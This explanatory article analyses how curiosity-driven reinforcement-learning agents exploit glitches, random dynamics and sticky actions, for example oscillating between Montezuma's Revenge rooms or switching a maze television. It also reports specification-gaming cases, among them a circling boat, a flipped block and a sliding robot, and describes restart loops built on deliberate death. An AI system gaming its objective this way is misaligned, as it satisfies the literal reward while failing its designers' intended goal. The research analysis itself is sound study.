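# How curiosity-driven agents exploit simulator glitches and unintended environment dynamics

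## What a curiosity reward is and what counts as a glitch

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward. The reward is usually tied to a task, such as scoring points in a video game or moving a simulated robot as far as possible. A curiosity-driven agent gets some or all of its reward for encountering things that are new to it or that it predicts badly. Researchers use such agents mainly where task rewards are too rare to learn from.

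Curiosity rewards sometimes produce odd behaviour. One agent, playing both sides of Pong, kept the ball in play until the game stopped responding. Another was moving back and forth between two rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by the end of its training. Whether such behaviour counts as an exploit depends on exactly what the agent was rewarded for.

### Task reward and curiosity reward

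The *agent* is the learning program, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on: a game, say, or a simulated robot on a track. At each time step $t$ the agent receives an *observation* $x_t$, typically the current screen image, and picks an action $a_t$. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward $r_t$. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, in practice a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less, which *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) writes in the standard form as

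$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When it is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. An *episode* is one run through the environment, for example from the opening screen to "game over".

Task reward, which most papers call extrinsic reward, comes from the designer or the game and marks progress towards the intended goal. Curiosity reward, or intrinsic reward, is a number the agent's own software computes from the agent's experience. Many systems use both. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the usual combination as $r_t = e_t + \beta i_t$, where $e_t$ is the task reward, $i_t$ the curiosity reward and $\beta$ a weight. Without $e_t$, the agent receives only curiosity reward.

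*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) points out that psychologists use "curiosity" as an umbrella term for several kinds of information-seeking. In the most familiar sense, a curious person wants to know a particular thing and stops being curious once they learn it. Machine curiosity is usually a number that goes up when a prediction fails or a screen looks unfamiliar, with no particular question to be answered.

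The game Montezuma's Revenge shows why a curiosity reward is useful. The player crosses rooms full of traps, and even with the best play the rewards are hundreds of steps apart. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) reported in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. An algorithm that learns only from points therefore has almost nothing to learn from. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) reported that most published agents averaged close to zero on the game. Their own agent, which had a curiosity reward added to the score, learned to pass consistently through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. Two years later, the best agent of Burda and colleagues often found 22. By then,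 other agents could reliably score about 2,500 points without any special exploration method, but the curious agents got much further.

The idea dates from around 1990. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model, the component that predicts the next input, was wrong. As the model learned, the reward would shrink, and the controller would get "bored" and move on to whatever the model still predicted badly. In a second paper that year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, he described the weakness of this scheme. Inherently random parts of an environment stay unpredictable however long the model trains, so the controller keeps collecting reward there while the model learns nothing. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in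 which an agent keeps watching a screen of static. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward improvement in the predictions (a learning-progress reward) instead of raw error. Much of the later work returned to raw error, largely because improvement is hard to measure efficiently in large networks.

### Three formulas

The closest descendant of the 1990 idea pays for errors in predicting what an action will do. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained a *forward model*, a network that takes the current observation and the chosen action and predicts the next observation. It predicts a compressed description and not the image itself. Write $\phi(x)$ for this description, a list of numbers ("features") that another network extracts from the screen, and $\hat{\phi}(x_{t+1})$ for the forward model's guess. The curiosity reward is then

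$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(x_{t+1}) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2 ,$$

with $\eta$ a scaling constant. Suppose there are only two features, the model predicts (0.2, 0.5), and the next screen gives (0.6, 0.2). The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and with $\eta = 1$ the agent earns 0.125. An agent that walks through a door for the first time can expect a payment of this sort, because the model has no examples of the room behind it. After enough visits the model predicts the room well and the payment is close to nothing.

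The curiosity reward depends heavily on which features the agent has to predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels would stay in front of the tree indefinitely. They instead learned the features through *inverse dynamics*, training a network to guess which action the agent took between two successive observations. Moving leaves don't help with that guess, so training doesn't push the network to encode them. The features should end up tracking what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as another vehicle, and ignoring the rest. But if the agent's own action sets off a random change, that change helps identify the action, so training encourages the network to encode it.

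Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, gives up predicting the future. It uses two networks that look at the same observation. The weights of the target network $f$ start out random and never change. The predictor $\hat{f}$, with weights $\theta$, trains on the agent's experience to reproduce the target's output, and the reward is its remaining error:

$$i_t = \lVert \hat{f}(x;\theta) - f(x) \rVert^2 .$$

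The target's output means nothing in itself. The method works because neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar screen. To check this, the team trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying share of one other digit. The error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training set grew. The reward followed a similar pattern in Montezuma's Revenge, spiking when the agent first picked up a torch and rising less sharply at rare but already familiar moments. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor has a fixed right answer to learn even when what happens next in the game is random.

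Count-based bonuses have the oldest and simplest form of the three. The agent counts its visits $n(s)$ to each state $s$ and earns a bonus of $1/n(s)$ or, more often, $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. With the square root, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This is enough in a small grid of squares, but on an Atari screen almost no image recurs exactly, so nearly every count would stay at zero or one.

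Bellemare and colleagues got round this with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens seen so far, and compared the probability before one more sighting, $\rho$, with the probability after it, $\rho'$:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho} .$$

If a screen's probability rises from 1 in 100 to 2 in 101, the formula gives a pseudo-count of 1, as if the agent had seen that screen once in 100 screens. A screen that resembles many earlier ones gets a high pseudo-count even if it has never appeared before. The bonus in the Atari experiments was $0.05\,(\hat{N}+0.01)^{-1/2}$, where $\hat{N}$ is the pseudo-count and the small constant keeps the bonus finite for a new screen.

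These methods are still current. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) presents forward-prediction error as the simplest case of curiosity and random network distillation as a standard variant. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes a robot-learning system that computes its curiosity reward from the errors of its vision and world models.

### The 54-environment study

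Several of the cases that people retell come from *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a study of what agents do when curiosity is their only reward. The researchers ran forward-prediction agents in 54 environments, 48 of which were Atari games. The others were Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two scenes from the robot simulator Roboschool (a walking "ant" with eight joints, and a juggling task with one paddle and two balls), and two three-dimensional mazes, one of which contained a television whose channel the agent could change.

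In the main runs, the agents received no task reward, and the team used the game score only to measure what the agents had learned. In the maze experiments, the team added a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, so any case from the maze involves an agent with both a curiosity reward and a task reward. In a side experiment on five Atari games, they combined the game score with a lightly weighted curiosity reward.

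The agents also received no end-of-episode signal. In most training set-ups the agent is told when a game is over, but Burda and colleagues argue that this leaks information about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, a fixed reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, losing the last life just sends the agent back to the opening screen, and later curiosity rewards still count towards the return. The agents learned to avoid dying anyway. The team attributes this to the opening screens, which were so familiar by then that they gave very little curiosity reward.

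Most experiments trained a single agent on 128 copies of an environment running in parallel. The mazes and Roboschool scenes were limited to 32 copies, while a large Mario experiment used 2,048. With 128 copies, each step of play adds 128 steps to the shared experience, so the agent encounters rare events more often. The agents saw the last four frames as small greyscale images, so anything that depended on earlier events could look random to the forward model even when the game fully determined it.

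Curiosity mostly led agents to play the games as their makers intended, and the exploits are exceptions. Agents with inverse-dynamics features collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and those with features from a fixed random network did so in 70 per cent. In the large Mario experiment, the agent discovered 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suspect that game designers place new sights along the route to points, so that seeking novelty often also raises the score. Curious agents did badly on a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, and in some cases did worse than an agent pressing buttons at random.

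### Glitches, unintended dynamics and loops

All these environments are built from layers of software, and any layer can have a flaw. An *emulator* is a program that imitates an old machine well enough to run its original software. Atari research uses one that imitates the Atari 2600 console. A *game engine* is ready-made software that handles graphics, movement and collisions for games. The two mazes are built on the Unity engine. A *physics simulator* calculates how bodies move and touch, usually in small time steps. Its results are approximations, and unusual movements can make them differ greatly from real mechanics.

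A *glitch* is behaviour of a game, emulator or physics engine that its makers did not intend. After the Pong agent had played for a certain number of steps, the emulator began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions. By Burda and colleagues' account, the long rallies broke their emulator, which makes this a glitch.

With *unintended dynamics*, the software works as programmed, but the agent uses it in a way that the experimenter did not expect. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a task in which a simulated robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The simulator made no error, since real blocks can also be turned over.

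A *degenerate loop* is a short cycle of actions that the agent keeps repeating for reward instead of exploring further. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent that earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and never finished the race. The term describes the behaviour, whatever its cause, so a loop can exploit a glitch or the environment's ordinary rules.

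Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The flipped block and the circling boat both qualify, but the term less clearly fits an agent whose only objective is its own surprise.

### A test for the cases

Accounts of these incidents often leave out what the agent was earning reward for, and then a boat chasing points and an agent chasing prediction errors look like the same phenomenon. Three questions keep them apart:

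1. Was curiosity the reward, alone or on top of a task reward?
2. Was the behaviour unintended, either as a glitch or as a use of the environment that the experimenters had not expected?
3. Is there evidence that the behaviour itself paid curiosity reward?

The boat fails the first question because it was collecting task reward. So does another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The robot found a real flaw in a physics simulator, but curiosity didn't lead the robot to it.

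The third question matters most, and two behaviours in Montezuma's Revenge show why. The agent that shuffled between two rooms was rewarded for forward-prediction error as well as for score. Burda and colleagues ran the game with sticky actions, meaning the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. Close to a doorway, the forward model could not predict whether the next step would carry the agent through. The error stayed high however long the model trained, and the reward was calculated directly from that error.

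An agent using random network distillation also behaved strangely in the same game. Once it had collected the points it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Its reward included curiosity, but nobody had intended to teach it to seek danger. Burda and colleagues conjecture that it did so because dangerous moments are hard to reach and so may be rare in its past experience. This is plausible, but it remains a guess until someone measures the reward during the jumps.

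The best evidence is a record of the curiosity reward during the behaviour, or a comparison run in which researchers remove the suspected source and the behaviour stops. An argument from the formula, as with the doorway, is weaker but can still be convincing when the source of the error is known. Even that argument is incomplete for the Pong glitch, because long rallies may well have earned curiosity reward themselves, and a long enough rally reaches the emulator's limit whether or not the flashing colours earn any.

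## Why an exploit pays curiosity reward, and for how long

To argue from the formula that a behaviour produced curiosity reward, we need to know why the agent's predictions were wrong at that point. Some prediction errors shrink as the agent repeats the behaviour, which reduces the reward, but others stay the same size however often the agent repeats it.

### Four sources of prediction error

In the random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues list four reasons for a high prediction error: too little training data, randomness, a model that is too weak or lacks necessary information, and optimisation that fails to find the best available model. Only the first makes prediction error useful as a measure of novelty. In practice the causes occur together, and the agent receives a single number that does not separate them.

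The model's predictions can be wrong because it has trained on too few similar cases. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more experience removes it. It makes exploits rewarding while they are new, such as a bug that drops the player's character through the floor into an area the designers never finished. If the bug works the same way every time, the model learns to predict what comes next and the reward fades.

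This source depends on the model generalising imperfectly. Burda and colleagues consider the objection that a powerful enough optimiser might find a predictor that copies the random target network on every input, after which no screen would look new. Their experiment with handwritten digits suggests that ordinary gradient training does not find such a predictor.

Noisy-TV exploits rely on sources of randomness, such as static, coin flips, or the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge. In the 54-environment study, Burda and colleagues define the general form of the curiosity reward as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened next. Even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of its randomness, so the agent will seek the most random transitions it can find.

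Missing information can have the same effect, as it could for the agents that saw only the last four frames. If a lamp lights on every tenth press of a button and the model cannot count presses, its best forecast is always "one-tenth lit". With lit and unlit one unit apart, the squared error averages 0.09 per press forever, just as it would if the lamp lit at random one time in ten. A model that kept count would soon predict the lamp perfectly, and the agent would get no more curiosity reward from it. Burda and colleagues add that a poor learning algorithm or too limited a class of models can also have this effect. Glitches may often involve missing information, because they can depend on the contents of a program's memory that never reach the screen.

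The last source of prediction error, failed optimisation, occurs when the network could represent the right answer but training does not find it. It can add to an exploit's curiosity reward almost anywhere, and the errors it produces look much like those from the other three sources.

Random network distillation removes randomness and missing information as sources of prediction error, because the target is fixed and the designer can choose a predictor capable of matching it. Error can still come from too little data or failed optimisation, so even this method can give too much reward for something the agent has already seen many times.

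### Fading and constant payments

For a reward based on squared error, a standard identity separates the part that training can remove from the part that it cannot. Let $y$ be the outcome, $\bar{y}$ its average and $\hat{y}$ the model's prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{y}-y\rVert^2 = \lVert \hat{y}-\bar{y}\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y) .$$

When the curiosity reward is a model's squared prediction error, its average is the sum of two terms. The first is the model's squared error in predicting the average outcome, which learning drives towards zero. The second is the variance of the outcomes. A glitch that always has the same result has no variance, so its reward can fall to zero. If the result is random, the average reward can't fall below the variance.

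A worked illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the two compare. A deterministic glitch starts with a squared error of 1, and the model's error shrinks by 1 per cent with each visit. The squared error then shrinks by a factor of 0.99² = 0.9801, and the rewards over an unlimited number of visits add up to

$$1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9801} \approx 50 .$$

If a fair coin instead decides between two outcomes at distance 1 from each other, the best prediction is the midpoint. This is always wrong by 0.5, so each toss gives a reward of 0.25, the squared error, however long the model trains.

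| Visits | Glitch: reward on this visit | Glitch: total so far | Coin: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 70 | 0.25 | 37.9 | 17.5 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 50.3 | 250.0 |

The coin's total reward overtakes the glitch's after about 200 visits. The agent has reason to switch sooner, because reward it has already collected doesn't affect which choice is better now, and from about the 70th visit on, a coin toss gives more reward than another visit to the glitch. The comparison also depends on how far apart the coin's two outcomes are. If they were twice as far apart, each toss would give a reward of 1, and the glitch would never give more than that.

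These figures apply to an agent that predicts what happens next. An agent using random network distillation would learn to predict the target network's output for both resulting screens, and the coin would stop producing curiosity reward.

Experiments show this fading. *RIDE* (2020), which introduces a curiosity reward for changing the environment, reports that in a maze of twelve rooms, the bonuses from forward prediction, random network distillation and visit counts all fell to very low values early in training. The rewards for familiar and novel actions then hardly differed, so the agents got stuck in parts of the maze. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues saw curiosity-only agents score well when they first interacted with certain objects and then score less consistently. They explain that the agent has no incentive to continue such interactions once they become repetitive.

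### What keeps a learnable exploit paying

The calculation assumes that the model keeps what it learns, but neural networks often don't. Training on new examples can overwrite what a network learned from old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. An old glitch could then become surprising again.

Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, measured this in the Atari game James Bond. Every run opens on the same image, yet under random network distillation the bonus for that image kept rising when it should have fallen steadily. The player can move in only one direction, and runs get longer as the agent improves, so the predictor trains on more and more other screens before the opening image comes up again.

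A small experiment supports that explanation. The team built a 10-by-10 grid and gave each square a random list of 32 numbers as its appearance. An agent started at the centre and wandered, but could not step back onto its starting square. When every episode lasted 200 steps, the prediction error for the starting square kept falling. The error rose when each episode was ten steps longer than the last, or when the agent never restarted.

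Hwang and colleagues also recorded one James Bond run and scored its frames with predictors from three stages of training. Just before the agent died, the bonus was lower with the predictor from 60 million frames than with the one from 20 million, but it had risen again by 100 million. They suggest that the agent had begun to reach the ocean more often, where the background and enemies are different, and that this made the predictor worse at predicting the earlier scenes. Using a separate predictor for each kind of scene kept the bonus for the opening image roughly level after an initial rise, and raised the average James Bond score from 2,946 to 13,073. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the same change reduced the score from 210 to zero.

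To test how much harm forgetting can do, the team made a count-based agent forget by multiplying all its visit counts by a constant at every iteration in a six-room MiniGrid task (a small grid-world puzzle). Without forgetting, the agent reached an average task reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. Losing 0.1 per cent of each count per iteration brought the reward close to zero. At that rate, if the agent has seen a view 100 times and then does not see it for about 4,600 iterations, the view's count falls to 1 and its bonus rises from 0.1 back to 1. The experiment measured task reward, so it does not establish that the agent returned to a particular spot to collect the restored bonus.

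An earlier result suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. *Never Forget* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) trained agents with the forward-prediction reward of Pathak and colleagues in ViZDoom, a research environment based on the shooter Doom. After about 10 million steps, the curiosity reward jumped and performance dropped. Yang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, which they say results from the model's limited capacity and the difficulty of predicting the next frame. Their replacement, which estimates how objects move between two frames, avoided the drop with fewer parameters, so the prediction task is a more likely cause than the size of the network. The drop in performance might also have caused the jump in reward, if a failing agent wandered into places it had rarely seen.

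Designers sometimes slow the fading deliberately. When Burda and colleagues went from 32 parallel copies of a game to 128, they trained the predictor on only a quarter of the experience so that the bonus would not fade faster. They wanted the policy to have time to find short-lived rewards and use them to reach new places. The delay also prolongs the reward for an exploit. In the worked illustration, if the model learned from one visit in four, the total bonus from the deterministic glitch would be about 200 instead of 50. The effect on performance is less clear. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compared eight curiosity rewards under matched conditions and varied how often the supporting networks trained, from every update down to 1 per cent of updates. No setting was best across rewards and environments.

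#### Memories that start empty

Some agents begin each episode with a blank record of what they have seen. In *Never Give Up* (2020), the main part of the curiosity reward depends on how much the current screen differs from what the agent has already seen in that episode. A state visited thousands of times in earlier episodes therefore earns as much of this reward as a completely new one, if both are equally unfamiliar within the current episode. Repeating a glitch within an episode earns less each time, but the reward returns to its full size for the first visit in the next episode.

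The method also has a lifelong part, a multiplier based on random network distillation, which could in principle cancel the payment for old discoveries. The formula in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) rules this out:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, L\} .$$

Here $\alpha_t$ measures lifelong novelty and $L$ is a fixed upper limit. An $\alpha_t$ below 1 counts as 1, so the reward never falls below its episodic value, however familiar a state becomes. A learnable glitch within reach of the starting point can therefore give the agent reward once per episode indefinitely. This is an inference from the formula, and neither paper records such behaviour.

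Wiping the memory makes sense when each episode takes place in a different level, because comparing the current level with earlier ones can mislead the agent. Yuan and colleagues trained curiosity-only agents on Super Mario Bros. with a random level in each episode, and the two best single rewards both measured novelty within the episode.

#### Dividing by a shrinking number

Prediction errors differ greatly in size between games and between early and late training. Burda and colleagues therefore divide the curiosity reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the curiosity returns. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) similarly divides by a running standard deviation of the rewards themselves. As the agent learns its environment, the standard deviation shrinks, so an error of the same size produces a larger reward. If a glitch keeps producing an error of 0.02,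 its reward rises from 0.02 to 1 as the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.02.

The effect of this scaling on behaviour depends on the agent's other rewards. If curiosity is the only reward, dividing everything by the same number doesn't change how behaviours rank, but it does keep small differences in reward from vanishing during training. If the agent also earns points whose scale stays fixed, the remaining curiosity reward in this example now counts fifty times as much relative to those points. Both effects follow from the arithmetic, but confirming them in a particular case would require recording the raw and scaled rewards while the agent repeats the exploit.

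The available experiments are relevant to this question but don't settle it. Yuan and colleagues found that with almost all their curiosity rewards, agents failed to explore unless the rewards were normalised in some way, so leaving the division out is not an easy fix. They measured how well the agents did, but not which leftover errors grew. *DEIR* (2023) reports a related problem with normalising advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent had estimated. In ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, this normalisation helped early exploration but occasionally left the policy trapped in a local optimum. This did not happen in MiniGrid, and it is unclear what kept the ProcGen agents trapped.

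Guo and colleagues' method includes an optional step that subtracts a running mean from the scaled rewards and sets negative results to zero, so that the agent works first on what it predicts worst. If the smaller errors persist, they later become the largest, and the agent pursues them in turn. This is sensible when the remaining errors are learnable, but if they come from randomness, the rule would eventually direct the agent to them.

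Lasting bonuses can also hurt an agent that has a task. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they can make the agent over-explore actions it already understands well and bias its final policy away from the best one for the task.

### What happens at "game over"

How long an exploit yields curiosity reward also depends on whether rewards count after the agent dies. An *episodic* return sums future rewards only until the episode ends, so death has a value of zero. If the return is *non-episodic*, the sum continues into the next game, and death has the value of the return the agent expects from the opening screen.

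Burda and colleagues explain their preference for non-episodic returns with an imagined player, Alice, who attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. She will probably lose the game, but if she succeeds she will see something new. An episodic agent in her position treats a lost game as the end of all future reward and may become too cautious. For Alice, losing means playing through the familiar opening again.

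The discount factor determines how much an agent loses by dying close to something new. If the nearest unexplored room is 500 steps from the start, a curiosity reward there is worth 0.7 per cent of its undiscounted value at the opening screen when $\gamma$ is 0.99, and 61 per cent when $\gamma$ is 0.999, so the agent with the lower $\gamma$ loses more by being sent back to the start.

Without the end-of-episode signal, an agent has no direct reason to avoid death. The agents in the 54-environment study avoided it only because dying returned them to opening screens that earned little curiosity reward, and that reason would weaken if an opening kept earning more. In James Bond, the measured bonus for the first image rose as the opening became less familiar to the predictor.

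Wiping the novelty memory at each restart could have a stronger effect. If returns are also non-episodic, an agent could die, find the first rooms new again, and collect the same curiosity reward in every life. With episodic returns, the agent would gain nothing this way, because the return ends at death. This is also deduced from the reward rules rather than observed.

Negative rewards create the opposite problem. Burda and colleagues note that they make an agent try to end the episode as quickly as possible. The normalisation in *DEIR* subtracts the average bonus before dividing, which makes every below-average bonus negative. With episodic returns, an agent facing a long stretch of familiar states could then get a higher return by dying early.

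#### Why points stay episodic

Burda and colleagues used episodic returns for the game score, unlike for the curiosity reward. With non-episodic returns, an agent could find a reward near the start, lose the game on purpose, and repeat this endlessly. Suppose a game gives 100 points after 50 steps and another 100 only at step 550. If dying takes five steps, an agent that keeps restarting has 1,000 points by step 550, while one that plays on has 200. Episodic returns remove this incentive because points from the next game don't count towards the current decision.

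This protection matters more for points than for curiosity reward because the game gives the same number of points every time. With a lasting novelty record, each repetition earns less curiosity reward, so a restart loop based on a learnable discovery eventually earns little. Forgetting or a wiped memory would remove that safeguard.

To use both kinds of return in one agent, Burda and colleagues trained the network to make two value estimates, one of future points and one of future curiosity reward. Total return is the sum of the two returns, so the network can learn the two estimates separately and then add them. Each return can also have its own discount factor, and their main experiments used 0.999 for points and 0.99 for curiosity.

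"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" compares episodic and non-episodic curiosity returns on Montezuma's Revenge, using agents trained without any reward from the game's score. The non-episodic agents found more rooms. A discount factor of 0.999 led to more rooms than 0.99, and one run at the higher setting reached 21. Four of the five runs at that setting achieved a best score of 6,700. With the task reward added, non-episodic curiosity still led to more rooms, but the gap was smaller and the average score was about the same either way.

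Later work makes the advantage of non-episodic returns look less fundamental. Guo and colleagues trained agents on the same game with only curiosity reward and episodic returns. Their agents visited more than 20 rooms on average over three runs, compared with the 17 they cite as the best published result for random network distillation. Their own version of random network distillation found fewer rooms under episodic returns, as expected. But it matched the published result, still with episodic returns, once they gave it a recurrent policy, a network that carries information forward from earlier steps.

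## Loops built on randomness: room boundaries, televisions and a firing button

A deterministic glitch stops producing curiosity reward once the agent's model has learned it. A random event keeps producing reward, and so does an event that the model is too weak to predict. Researchers have described agents stuck on a television, a doorway and a gun. The television was a deliberate test, while the other two cases occurred in ordinary experiments.

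### The television in the maze

For the 54-environment study, Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned +1 and everything else earned zero. Agents trained only on this task reward did not find the goal in any trial, so they had no reward to learn from. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach the goal every time.

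The team then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. They trained some agents with inverse-dynamics features and others with features from a fixed random network. The television drastically slowed learning, but with enough training, some runs still learned to reach the goal consistently.

The forward model can learn that the button changes the picture, but not which picture will come up. Suppose there are $K$ equally likely channels and any two of them are the same distance $d$ apart in the model's features. The best forecast is the average of all the channels, which leaves an average squared error of

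$$\frac{K-1}{2K}\,d^2 .$$

With two channels, the agent earns a reward of $0.25\,d^2$ per press, the same as for a coin toss. With ten channels it earns $0.45\,d^2$, and adding more never raises the reward above $0.5\,d^2$. The reward depends more on how different the pictures look, because doubling the distance $d$ between them quadruples it.

Neither random features nor inverse-dynamics features protect the agent. A random network encodes whatever is on the screen, including the television. Inverse-dynamics features tend to encode random changes that the agent's own actions trigger, such as a change of channel. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a known weakness.

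Some of the agents in the maze did get away from the television, although later accounts sometimes suggest that none did. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018), for example, reports that the agent learned to switch channels forever instead of moving. The theory predicts this for an agent with nothing more rewarding to do. The +1 reward at the goal probably helped some agents leave, because an agent can learn about it after reaching the goal a few times, and Burda and colleagues had chosen training settings that would let the network learn this rare reward quickly. They did not report a run with the television but without the goal reward, which would have shown whether curiosity alone ever leads an agent away.

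Comparing the mazes with and without the television gives good evidence that the television caused the delay. The learning curves don't show how much time the agents spent in front of it, though a video from the project shows one agent getting stuck there. Burda and colleagues also expected the slowdown. The experiment confirms that the noisy-TV problem can occur in practice, but we can't infer from it how often the problem arises when nobody has set it up.

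The team wrote in the August 2018 study that they had not observed the effect in their experiments on games, and that this was why they designed the maze.

### Why Atari games acquired random controls

In their October paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues reported the effect in Montezuma's Revenge. A change in how they ran the Atari games probably explains the difference.

The original Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and neither did the Arcade Learning Environment, the software that most Atari research uses. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) explains that this was a problem for measuring progress. If the same button presses always produce the same game, an agent can get a high score by memorising a sequence of presses without responding to the screen.

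Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which records the histories it has tried and follows the best one, occasionally taking a random action to look for improvements. In the game Asterix, it scored 6,909 points, while DQN, a well-known agent that learns from the screen, scored 3,501. They then switched on *sticky actions*, which gave the emulator a 0.25 probability at every time step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. The Brute's score fell to 308, but DQN still scored 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN went from 673 to 687.

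Machado and colleagues wanted randomness that would defeat memorisation without making the games harder for other agents. Their results show that this largely worked for agents that learn from the score. They did not test an agent rewarded for its own prediction error. For such an agent, the setting adds irreducible noise to a game that previously had none.

The October paper followed their recommendation and used a repeat probability of 0.25. The August paper's description of its Atari set-up mentions repeating each action for four frames, but not sticky actions. *See, Hear, Explore* (2020) tested its own curiosity method with and without sticky actions, and it associates sticky actions with work that came after the August study. If the August agents played without sticky actions, they had far less randomness to find.

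### Back and forth between two rooms

In the October experiment, Burda and colleagues compared two curiosity rewards. The predictor in their random network distillation agent normally reproduces the target network's output for the current screen. For the second reward, they made the predictor forecast the output for the next screen from the current screen and the chosen action, and kept the rest of the method the same. Both agents also received the game score, and a third agent received only the score.

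OpenAI, where Burda worked, wrote in its announcement of the research that it had expected curiosity to drive the agent to discover rooms and interact with objects, because the game is largely deterministic. In the paper, the team was more guarded and wrote that it had expected the two rewards to perform about equally well, except where the forward-prediction agent could exploit randomness.

| Final average score | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Pitfall! | Venture |
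|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | 400 | 33 | 0 | 1,712 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 8,666 | −3 | 1,859 |
| No curiosity reward | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 6,464 | 1,188 |

By the end of training in Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-prediction agent was oscillating between two rooms. It scored less than a sixth as much as the agent with no curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!, but it is harder to tell from those scores how much looping hurt performance. No agent scored above zero in Pitfall!, so the agents had no points to lose by looping, and even the agent without curiosity did poorly in Private Eye. In Venture, however, forward prediction worked well with the same sticky actions.

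#### The reward at the doorway

Suppose an agent standing just inside a room chooses a step that would take it through the doorway. With probability 0.75, the step happens and the next screen shows the new room. With probability 0.25, the emulator repeats the previous action instead and the agent stays where it is. Let $D$ be the distance between the features of the two possible screens.

The best forecast is three-quarters of the way from the old room to the new one. If the agent crosses, the forecast is wrong by $0.25D$. If it doesn't, the forecast is wrong by $0.75D$. The average squared error is

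$$0.75\,(0.25D)^2 + 0.25\,(0.75D)^2 = 0.1875\,D^2 .$$

No amount of training reduces this. A failed crossing gives nine times as much reward as a successful one because it is less likely.

Sticky actions affect the whole game, but the agent chose a doorway because a delayed step there decides which room fills the screen. In the middle of a room, the same delay moves the character by only a few pixels. If the features of two possible mid-room screens are a tenth as far apart as those of two different rooms, the leftover squared error in mid-room is only a hundredth as large.

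Turning back also matters, because the emulator's random repeat of the previous action has an effect only when the agent has chosen a different one. An agent that keeps reversing direction beside a doorway therefore meets this randomness far more often than one that walks straight through and keeps going.

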